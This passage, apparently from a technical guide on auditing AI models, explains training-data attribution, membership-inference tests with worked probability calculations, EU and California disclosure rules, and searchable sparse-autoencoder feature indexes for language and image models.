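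Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found the opposite ranking when they removed the overlap in wording that helps BM25. They replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On a model with 8 billion weights, BM25's recall in the top 50 was then 31%, compared with 63% for gradient cosine. Comparing the model's activations also reached 63%, with less computation. Yu and colleagues found activation comparison weak in every setting, so its success here may not transfer to a new task.

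Gradient scores, like keyword and similarity search, also tend to respond to topic more than stance. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well each method found them. They then added examples in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request. On the 8-billion-weight model, the score of a gradient method called LESS dropped from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect, because it flagged many refusals as unsafe. WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.83 before the change and 0.82 after. A classifier is the better choice for an auditor who wants to find harmful documents rather than explain a particular output.

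### Testing an attribution by retraining

The most convincing way to test an attribution is to retrain without the documents it names, in these steps:

1. Choose the attribution method and the number of documents to remove before seeing any results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone could otherwise pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.
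2. Remove the top-ranked documents, retrain with the same settings, and record the probability of the output.
3. Do the same after removing equal numbers of random documents and of documents chosen by BM25.
4. Repeat each run with several random seeds, because two models trained on the same data still differ a little.

Yu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, with eight seeds. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 30%, or by 46% with their changes. For TRAK, the new loss alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%. These results are better evidence than the recall figures because they measure a change in the model.

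A small drop is harder to interpret. If 500 pages state a fact and the auditor removes the top 10, the model may still learn it from the other 490. Each of the 10 could have had a real effect, even if the rest of the corpus made that effect unnecessary. Removing larger groups of documents helps, but makes it harder to tell which ones mattered.

Adding documents instead tests how more text of the same kind would affect the model. The two tests can give different results, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that the documents that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

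Researchers have mostly run retraining tests on small models or on fine-tuning, because of the cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Chang and colleagues' model has 8 billion weights and went through 160 billion tokens twice, so one run takes

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 3.2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²² operations.

A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need almost five years for one training run. Testing a single list with eight runs that omit the top documents and eight that omit random ones would take it 78 years. Methods that derive their scores from retraining need even more runs, usually tens of thousands according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025). The poisoning experiment with 72 models, described in the first section, comes closer to the necessary scale, but it tested documents the researchers had planted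 rather than ones an attribution method had selected.

Unlearning trains the finished model further to reduce what it has learned from chosen documents, which takes less compute than retraining it without them. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3 by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty. They estimated the influence of 5.68 million documents, sampled from 1.26 billion, and added up the scores within each of 576 categories. Literature and other writing about people had an unusually strong influence on the model's answers to questions about social situations. Making the model unlearn the most influential literary documents lowered its score on those questions more than making it unlearn random literary documents.

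Adding up scores by category is suited to tracing an ability that no single document teaches. But a sample of less than 0.5% could easily miss a small set of planted documents, and unlearning documents might damage the model in ways that leaving them out of training would not.

Checks of this kind that take less compute are still much better than none. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data in large language models.

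### Choosing a method

| The auditor's question | Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Where does this wording occur in the corpus? | Word-for-word matching, as in OLMoTrace | Corpus |
| Which documents state this claim? | BM25, with similarity search for other wordings, then reading | Corpus |
| Which documents push the model toward this output? | Gradient scores, checked with an extra training step | Corpus and weights |
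| Which kinds of text support this ability? | Gradient scores added up by category, checked by unlearning | Corpus and weights |
| Would the model behave differently without these documents? | Removal and retraining | Corpus, training code and a large computing budget |

An auditor can avoid most of the computation that gradient scores require by shortlisting documents with a keyword search and computing gradients only for those. Grosse and colleagues did this for some of their searches. It works well if the influential documents share distinctive words with the output, but a keyword search for "Disneyland" and "Walt Disney" would miss the page about Gerlaw City. Also scoring a random sample of the corpus gives the auditor some chance of noticing that other kinds of text are influential.

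## Testing for training data that cannot be inspected

Most developers do not publish their training corpus, so an auditor often has nothing to search. The auditor can instead run a membership test on the model. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so the test checks whether that probability is higher than it would be if the model had not been trained on the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to classifiers trained through commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's. It showed that such models could reveal whose records were in their training data, which is sensitive information when the records are hospital discharges.

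Language models are harder to test because they typically see a document only once or a few times among trillions of tokens.

### Three ways to score a text

The usual tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the text. Anyone with the weights can compute them, and some developers supply them through their interfaces. Let p be the probability of a token given the tokens before it, and L the number of tokens.

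The loss score is the average surprise, and a low value suggests membership:

loss = −(1/L) × Σ log p.

The reference score compares the model with a second model that did not train on the text and gives each token a probability r. A high value suggests membership:

reference score = (1/L) × Σ (log p − log r).

Min-K% averages log p over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, usually with K = 20. The reasoning is that a text the model was not trained on tends to contain a few very surprising tokens. An average close to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

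Take "Put an onion in your sock", with invented probabilities for the five words after "Put" and natural logarithms:

| Word | Model (p) | Reference (r) | log p | log r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| onion | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 |
| in | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| your | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| sock | 0.05 | 0.005 | −3.00 | −5.30 |

The loss is 2.30, the Min-20% score is −4.61 (from "onion" alone) and the reference score is 0.46. Only the reference score reflects that the model assigns "sock" ten times the probability that a similar model does. A loss of 2.30 means little by itself, because a cliché absent from the training data can have a lower loss than a strange sentence that was in it.

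### The flaw in the early benchmarks

To evaluate a membership test, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). When the corpus was secret, they often relied on dates. WikiMIA, a benchmark from 2023, used Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events from 2023 onward as non-members.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that it is possible to tell these pages apart without a model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best published test had found 43.2% of the members. A rule that only looked for dates in the text found 52.3%, and a classifier that only counted words found 94.7%. Methods of this kind beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks in the paper. Even a one-month gap left clues, since scientific papers from March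 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a certain conference's template marker.

The published tests may have detected some real traces of training, but these benchmarks could not show it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue more broadly that a test on ordinary text needs a known false-alarm rate to convince a judge. This rate is how often the test would flag a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring it would require training such models, which outsiders cannot do for a commercial system. Some researchers had proposed comparing a published article with its author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that other sites quote and discuss the article once it is published, so a model can learn its wording without having trained on the article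 itself.

### What better-controlled studies found

One possible explanation for weak results was that researchers had used weak tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore tried one of the strongest, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them have seen any given text. The score is then

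probability of the observed loss if the model saw the text / probability of the observed loss if it did not.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models per attack. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. With a typical amount of data and one pass through it, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. Training a small model on half as much data, but with two passes, raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. An outside auditor could not afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, so even these modest figures are probably higher than they could achieve under similar conditions.

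In September 2026, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, proposed a score that needs no reference model. It corrects the loss for how uncertain the model was at each position:

score = average of (−log p − 0.5 × entropy),

where entropy is −Σ q log q over the probabilities q of all possible next tokens. The average covers only the first occurrence of each token, because repeats are easy to predict. A low score suggests membership. A low loss counts for more where the model was unsure what would come next, since an easy passage has a low loss anyway. (The name comes from physics, where free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy.)

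The paper's main results use benchmarks split by date, including WikiMIA, so they have the flaw described above. On a benchmark whose members and non-members come from the same sources, the score had an average AUC of 0.60 and detected 16.4% of members at a 5% false-alarm rate. Code raised the average. For the largest model, AUC was 0.865 on GitHub code, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 on Wikipedia, web pages and medical papers.

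*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, and used infini-gram to discard non-members that shared too many 13-token strings with the corpus. A word-counting classifier then scored an AUC of 0.50, as expected with matched texts. The best two of 18 membership tests reached only 0.68, and one of them just compares the loss with how well a file-compression program shrinks the text. Deliberately breaking the matching changed AUC by as much as 0.42.

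The most informative experiment is a randomised one by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026). They reran a late training stage of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, covering 50 billion tokens. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which of each pair to insert. Ai2's original run used the same data in the same order without the insertions, so the resulting model was a nearly perfect reference. The table covers 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once.

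| Score | Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | 0.519 |
| Min-K% | None | 0.527 |
| Reference score | The model before this training stage | 0.603 |
| Reference score | A run on the same data in another order | 0.745 |
| Reference score | The original run | 0.767 |

Even with the original run as reference, the test caught only 3.8% of members at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms. Dividing each document's score by its estimated random error raised this to 8.8%. The test caught 52% of short forum posts when they had their own threshold, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. It caught more scientific papers when they were repeated: 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These last three figures are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs.

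Turning the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place, so an auditor can still find traces in a finished assistant. But Banaei and colleagues studied one small model, and a larger one might retain more or less.

### What a positive result means

Suppose 1% of the texts under suspicion were in the training data, and a test detects 20% of members with a 1% false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged text is a member is

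(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0020 / 0.0119 ≈ 17%.

Among 10,000 texts, the test would flag 20 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. About five in six flagged texts would be non-members, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%.

A detection rate of 20% is optimistic for a document that the model saw once; Banaei and colleagues measured 3.8%. At that rate, a flagged document has a 0.8% chance of being a member if 0.2% of the candidates are members, 17% if 5% are, and 79% if half are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also reports that LiRA's precision falls well below its near-perfect published levels when members are rare and the model generalises well.

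An audit report should therefore state the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, the assumed share of members, and the reason for that assumption. Running a second test on the same text adds less evidence than it seems to, because most of these scores use the same token probabilities.

### Pooling evidence over a collection

A publisher may only need to know whether a developer used its archive, without proving it for any particular article. This is a much easier question. In the randomised experiment, inserted documents gained on average 0.0221 more log-probability per token than their partners, but the difference varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309. For one pair, the variation swamps the effect. Averaging over 13 pairs shrinks the standard error to 0.0309/√13, and

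0.0221 / (0.0309/√13) ≈ 2.6.

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a z-score of about 1.6, so 13 pairs are enough to detect training about 80% of the time. The same test needs 87 pairs when the reference is the model from before the training stage.

This works only if the comparison documents resemble the suspected ones in everything except membership. This requirement is called exchangeability. If none of the documents were members, swapping the two groups would not change the distribution of scores. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 scientific papers with forum posts, none of which they had inserted into the training data. The test wrongly classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials, because most of the text they had inserted consisted of other scientific papers, which had made the model better at the whole genre. Testing more papers would not help, because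 this error is the same for all of them and does not average out.

In November 2026, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, set out a procedure that covers single documents, whole collections and the most suspicious documents within a collection:

1. Split each document into chunks and combine several membership scores for each chunk. The weights come from documents whose membership is already known.
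2. Compare each chunk with n chunks from known non-members. Its p-value is (1 + the number that score at least as high) / (n + 1).
3. Average cot(π × p-value) over the document's chunks. This keeps a few strong chunks from getting lost. If one chunk in eight has a p-value of 0.01 and the rest have 0.5, the plain average is an unremarkable 0.44, but the cotangent is 31.8 for the first chunk and 0 for the others, which gives a high score of 4.0.
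4. Rank the document's score among those of other known non-members to get a p-value for the document.
5. For the collection, test whether its scores are distributed differently from the non-members' scores, by shuffling documents between the two groups many times.
6. To name suspects among m documents, sort their p-values from lowest to highest. Find the largest rank k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.10 × k/m, and name the first k documents. On average, at most 10% of the named documents will be non-members.

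Niu and colleagues prove that steps 4 to 6 keep errors within their stated limits if the scores are exchangeable. They tried the procedure on scientific papers and Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile. It identified 15.6% of individual members at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 4.2% for the loss. When half the papers in a collection were members, the collection test was positive for about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. Step 6 identified fewer than 10% of the members.

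The procedure did much better on medical questions and answers used to fine-tune a model, where step 6 identified about 75% of the members. Even there, a comparison set with too many long answers pushed the share of false identifications above 10% when members were rare. Step 1 also requires documents of known membership, which is a serious obstacle for an auditor working without the developer's help.

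### Random strings as evidence

Random strings solve the comparison problem because anyone can generate more of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher add a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model, the publisher computes its loss on the inserted number and on, say, 999 other random numbers in the same place. If the model never trained on the inserted number, all 1,000 are equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the inserted number has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. In general, if the publisher concludes that the model trained on the number whenever it has one of the k lowest losses among N candidates, the false-alarm rate is at most k/N.

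The publisher has to plant the numbers before the developer collects the data, and the developer's filters may remove them. A positive result can also come from a copy of the article, if another site reprinted it with its number and the model learned the number there.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, June 2026) pointed out that many texts already contain suitable strings. Programmers post cryptographic hashes, which are random-looking codes computed from files, and cryptocurrency users post wallet addresses. For each of 100 such strings in a dataset, the team generated 127 more in the same format and ranked the real one among them using a combination of membership scores. If the model was not trained on the dataset, the real strings should be spread evenly over the ranks.

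They tested four open models. All 31 tests on data the models had trained on gave p-values of 0.0031 or less, and all seven tests on other data gave 0.066 or more, so a cutoff of 0.01 produced no errors. The generated strings must match the originals exactly in format, since even a difference in capitalization can cause a false positive. The method suits code and technical forums but not most novels, which contain no hashes.

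### Lookups, court inspection and disclosure rules

An author can check some known datasets without statistics. The Atlantic has published searchable lists of books, videos and songs in collections that AI developers have used. In 2023 it covered Books3, a set of about 183,000 pirated books, and in 2025 it covered LibGen, a pirate library with millions of books and research papers. A hit shows only that the work is in the collection, so the author also needs evidence that the developer trained a model on that version of the collection. Meta's paper on its first Llama model names Books3 as training data, which supplies much of this evidence. The LibGen list is weaker evidence because it comes from a January 2025 snapshot, made after Meta had accessed the library. A title's absence from these lists proves little, since developers also buy and scan books.

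Courts can order a developer to open its corpus. In The New York Times v. OpenAI, OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers and experts search training data on two virtual machines that it controlled. In a November 20, 2024 letter to the court, the publishers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names, the publishers could not use it to show where their articles had been used to build the models. OpenAI denied destroying evidence and blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested. An auditor should keep a separate record of every query, dataset version and document identifier, as far as the court's confidentiality rules allow.

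Finding a work on a developer's computers does not prove that a model was trained on it. In its June 2025 order in Bartz v. Anthropic, the court found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept copies even after deciding not to train on them.

Courts can make developers disclose much more than disclosure laws do. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of scraped internet domains, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A small website will therefore probably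 not be listed, and the summary does not show which pages the developer kept from the domains that are.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must describe the sources or owners, say whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and give the number of data points, at least as a general range. Neither law requires a list of documents or gives the public a way to search the corpus.

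The summaries can still make a membership test more useful. If a developer names a dataset that contains the text, an auditor might reasonably raise the assumed chance of membership from 1% to 50%. A positive result from the test with a 20% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would then mean a 95% chance of membership instead of 17%.

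## Making a model's internal features searchable

An auditor who has a model's weights can search the model itself, whether or not the corpus is available. Nothing inside the model has a name to look up, so the auditor first has to build an index:

1. Choose one or more layers.
2. Run a large sample of text through the model and record the activations at those layers for every token.
3. Choose the units to list. These can be a layer's own neurons or the entries of a feature dictionary, a longer list of directions learned from the activations.
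4. For each unit, store the passages that activate it most strongly.
5. Write a label for each unit, a short description of what makes it fire.
6. Index the labels and passages for searching.

The result is much like an inverted index, with units in place of words and passages in place of documents. Unlike a word, though, a unit is just a number to the person searching until someone labels it.

The recordings take up little space. For 10 million tokens and a layer of 4,000 neurons, at 2 bytes per number, they need

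10⁷ × 4,000 × 2 = 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes,

or 80 gigabytes. Dictionary features need even less, because only a few of them fire on each token. With 50 per token, and 6 bytes to store the number and strength of each, the total is 3 gigabytes.

Listing neurons requires no extra training, and a later section gives the case for it. But a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Most feature indexes therefore use a dictionary, usually from a sparse autoencoder.

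### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a long list of features. Its encoder (unrelated to the encoders used in similarity search) turns an activation x into one number per feature:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights, the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and bᵢ is a constant that sets how easily the feature fires. The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to the features' strengths, along with a constant c:

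rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c.

Training adjusts all these weights and constants to minimise

loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets its strength. The directions must have a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty just by making every entry smaller and every direction longer.

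In the two-neuron example from the first section, "bridge" was the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "French" was (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the model also represents "recipe" as (−0.6, 0.8). Three features now share two neurons, as the superposition hypothesis describes, so some of them must overlap. An English text about a bridge produces the activation (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder weights equal the directions and all the constants are zero, the entries are:

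| Feature | Calculation | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 | 1.00 |
| French | 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.00 |
| recipe | −0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.28 |

The "recipe" feature fires although the text contains no recipe. The rebuilt activation is (0.43, 1.02), and the squared error is about 0.08. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.13, for a loss of 0.21. If training lowers the constant for "recipe" to −0.28, that entry drops to zero, the rebuilt activation matches the original exactly, and the loss falls to 0.10.

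The penalty also makes every feature's value slightly too low. For example, lowering "bridge" from 1.00 to 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the squared error and cuts the penalty by 0.005, so training lowers the value to 0.95.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by replacing the penalty with a rule that the encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the English text's "bridge" entry stays at exactly 1.00. But a French text about a bridge, with activation (1.4, 0.2), has both "bridge" and "French" at 1.00, so k = 1 would remove one of them. With k = 2, the encoder would keep the false "recipe" entry for the English text.

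A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. Keeping the three largest entries across these two texts retains all three correct ones and drops "recipe". *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that this method reconstructed the activations of two language models more accurately than a fixed k, at an average of 32 active features per token.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on artificial data with 128 features that, unlike those of a real language model, were already known. An autoencoder that kept 20 entries per input recovered 98.4% of them, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%.

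### From 512 neurons to millions of features

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and published a browser that let anyone look through the features. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One feature in the largest dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained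 only on text, and more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

A dictionary's size can be misleading, because some features never fire. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic counted a feature as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. By this measure, 2% of their smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4 with only 7% dead, partly by training dead features to reduce the error left by the active ones. Their dictionary therefore had about 15 million working features, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's largest, which was twice the size.

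### Writing labels automatically

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use another language model to do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source procedure for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They record where features fire in 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens where the feature fired, list how strongly it fired on them, and ask for a short description of what the passages have in common.

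Labelling features this way costs about $200 per million, so a dictionary of 34 million features would cost about $6,800. EleutherAI, the research group behind the procedure, estimated that older methods would have cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features.

The label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. Using only the passages that activate the feature most strongly tends to produce a specific label that leaves out weaker cases. Using passages from the whole range of activation strengths can produce a label too vague to be useful. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strongest passages might produce "the Golden Gate Bridge", and a mixture might produce "famous places". Paulo and colleagues also expect poor labels for features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context.

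Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model write words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple pattern. One labelling method on Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring models' internal features, therefore also gives the labelling model the ten output words that the feature promotes most.

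A label is a guess based on a few dozen passages. The next section covers how to score it.

### Ways to query the index

| The auditor supplies | The search returns | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Features whose labels contain it | Concepts with one standard name |
| A description | Features whose labels have similar embeddings | Concepts that a label could word in many ways |
| Example texts | Features that fire on them | Behaviour that is easier to show than to name |
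| Output words | Features that make those words more likely | Explaining why a model says something |
| Nothing, and browses a map | Groups of related features | Finding out what there is to ask about |

Neuronpedia covers about 50 million features and other directions from open models. An auditor can search it by label similarity or by running a text through a model. It also hosts 8.6 million plain neurons, according to its *Introduction*.

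Searching feature labels is quick, but the results overlap and depend entirely on what the labelling model wrote. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, Neuronpedia lists a feature at layer 17 labelled "inquiries about searching and exploring various places or meanings" and another at layer 28, from a different dictionary, labelled "keywords and search-related phrases in the context of database queries and article searches". The labels don't show whether these are two concepts or one concept seen twice, so the number of matching labels is not a reliable count of the concepts the model represents.

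Users can search for features by running an example text through the model and seeing which features fire. They don't need the features' labels until they read the results, but they still need to be careful about how the results are ranked. Neuronpedia gives the example of a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user ranks features by how strongly they fire on the title, the top result is a feature for the word "Great" rather than the novel.

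*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a version of this search that shows the top features for each token. It can hide features that fire on a large share of text, which otherwise crowd out the informative ones. Lin, who created Neuronpedia, entered several words beginning with "z" and found a feature that seemed to respond to that letter. The feature then fired on all 427 z-words from a Scrabble list. This is good evidence of recall, but measuring precision would require testing the feature on words that begin with other letters.

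A single text has many properties, and any of them can activate a feature. Comparing two sets of examples narrows this down. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, does so for an image generator, using images in which a program has outlined the object of interest. The score for a feature is

its share of all feature activation on the object − its share on other objects.

A feature that supplies 4% of the activation on horses and 1% on other objects scores 0.03. Baker then looks for the smallest number of top-ranked features that lets a simple classifier reach 95% of the accuracy it achieves with all the features.

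The same comparison would help with text. An auditor looking for features related to belief in a bogus fever remedy could compare pages that recommend it with pages that debunk it. Features for onions, socks and fevers would fire on both sets and mostly cancel out, whereas keyword and similarity search can confuse the two sets because they share these topics. A feature that fires more on the recommendations could still reflect their style rather than their stance, so the two sets should be as alike as possible in other ways.

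An auditor can search a classifier's features by the model's mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool that does this for a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The sparse autoencoder represents a layer of 768 numbers with 6,144 features, 8 of which are active on each token. If the auditor selects "technology articles that the model called business", the tool ranks features by how often that mistake occurs among the articles that activate each one.

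**Output words.** A language model ends with a table of weights that turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a feature's direction by this table shows which words the feature promotes directly. For the layer-17 feature above, the top word is "search". An auditor investigating why a model keeps recommending onions could use the same table to list the features that most raise the score of "onion".

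This query misses most features. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features whose top words form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "ice". In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features qualified. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from nearly zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. These percentages depend on cutoffs they chose by inspection, but the share still rose through Llama's layers when they varied the cutoffs.

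In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a single feature with coherent top words usually changed the score of its top word more than switching off a similar feature without coherent top words. This held in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model. The prediction from the weights is therefore reliable for features with coherent top words.

**Maps.** All these queries require the auditor to know what to look for. A map places similar features close together so that the auditor can browse them. In March 2026, Marcílio-Jr and Eler introduced a map-based tool called Concept Explorer in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. They ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small open model, and stored the 16 strongest contexts for each of 36,864 features. GPT-5-mini labeled each feature, and a text encoder turned each label into an embedding.

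The map has several levels. The top level shows a limited number of landmark features, and selecting one shows its neighbours on the level below. One landmark opened into 20 features, including programming symbols, list separators and "placeholder markers" such as double angle brackets. Marcílio-Jr and Eler present these concepts as discoveries about the model, but some probably come from their labelling prompt, which used double angle brackets to mark the tokens that activated a feature. At least one label describes its tokens as highlighted with such brackets.

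Distance on this map depends on the wording of the labels, so two features with similar labels appear close together even if they have different functions. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts the distances further. Isolated points can represent rare concepts, but on a map of Llama features from the company Goodfire, many of them were features for formatting tokens and repeated chat boilerplate.

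A map is most useful for a broad first look. When Google PAIR mapped 16,384 features of a Gemma model, many concerned programming, which probably reflects the training data. An auditor without access to that data could treat this as a hint about what it contains, but not as a measurement.

### Reusing a dictionary for another model

Every new model normally needs its own dictionary and labels. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this work by linking the new model to one that already has them. They run the same 500,000 texts through both models, record each unit's highest activation on each text, and calculate the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations. They can then build a query from labelled features in the old model, such as those for chess, and apply the rotation to find the matching units in the new one.

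The example queries worked well. One, a chess feature from a Gemma dictionary, led to neurons in three versions of Llama that fired on chess moves or chess software. Puri and colleagues estimate that the method cuts the cost of interpreting a new model by a factor of 10 to 100. But it can find only concepts that the old dictionary lists, so it is a poor way to look for anything unique to the new model.

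### Searching a vision model with text

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, make the neurons of image models searchable without writing labels first. They use a second model of the CLIP type, which gives texts and images embeddings in the same space:

1. For each neuron, find the images that activate it most. About 30 are enough.
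2. Crop each image to the part that caused the activation.
3. Compute the embeddings of the crops and average them. This average is the neuron's position in the second model's space.
4. Compute the embedding of the search text and rank neurons by

cosine(search text, neuron) − cosine(empty text, neuron).

The subtraction removes similarity unrelated to the search term. The auditor can also search with an image, or compare the neurons with a list of expected concepts and inspect any neurons that match none of the concepts.

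Dreyer and colleagues searched the neurons of ResNet50v2, a widely used image classifier. A search for "person" found neurons for hijabs and dark skin, and one for "watermark" found neurons for text printed over images. None of the neurons matched Angus or Hereford cattle.

They then audited how the model recognises an ox. They listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and irrelevant ones, such as palm trees, and measured how much each neuron contributed to the model's decisions. Neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed, because many training photographs show farmers working with oxen.

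To test whether this mattered, they generated images with these three things but no ox. When only one of the three was present, the model's "ox" scores were easy to distinguish from its scores for images of real oxen (an AUC above 0.98). When all three were present, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half the images. An auditor who tested one suspicious neuron at a time would have underestimated the problem.

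The team found that the model used irrelevant concepts for all 26 other classes they checked, including snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". These results show where to test the model, but they don't mean it gets those classes wrong, since background can be a helpful clue.

In a model for detecting skin cancer, the search found neurons for rulers, plasters and red skin, which should not influence a diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the layer's 512 neurons, but this made the model only slightly less sensitive to these things. Adding a red tint to images of harmless lesions still lowered its accuracy on them by more than 20%. The other 472 neurons probably still carried the information, spread too thinly for any of them to match "red skin". Retraining the model with artificial rulers, plasters and red tints added to random images worked much better than removing neurons.

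Averaging 30 crops can also fail when a neuron responds to two different things, because the average may lie between them and match neither. One passage in the paper describes neuron 179 of one layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass, and another describes it as responding to Indian people. Either the neuron responds to both or one of the references is wrong. An audit should record the model, layer and number of every unit it reports, along with the images or passages that the unit's description is based on.

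### Choosing the layer, dictionary and sample

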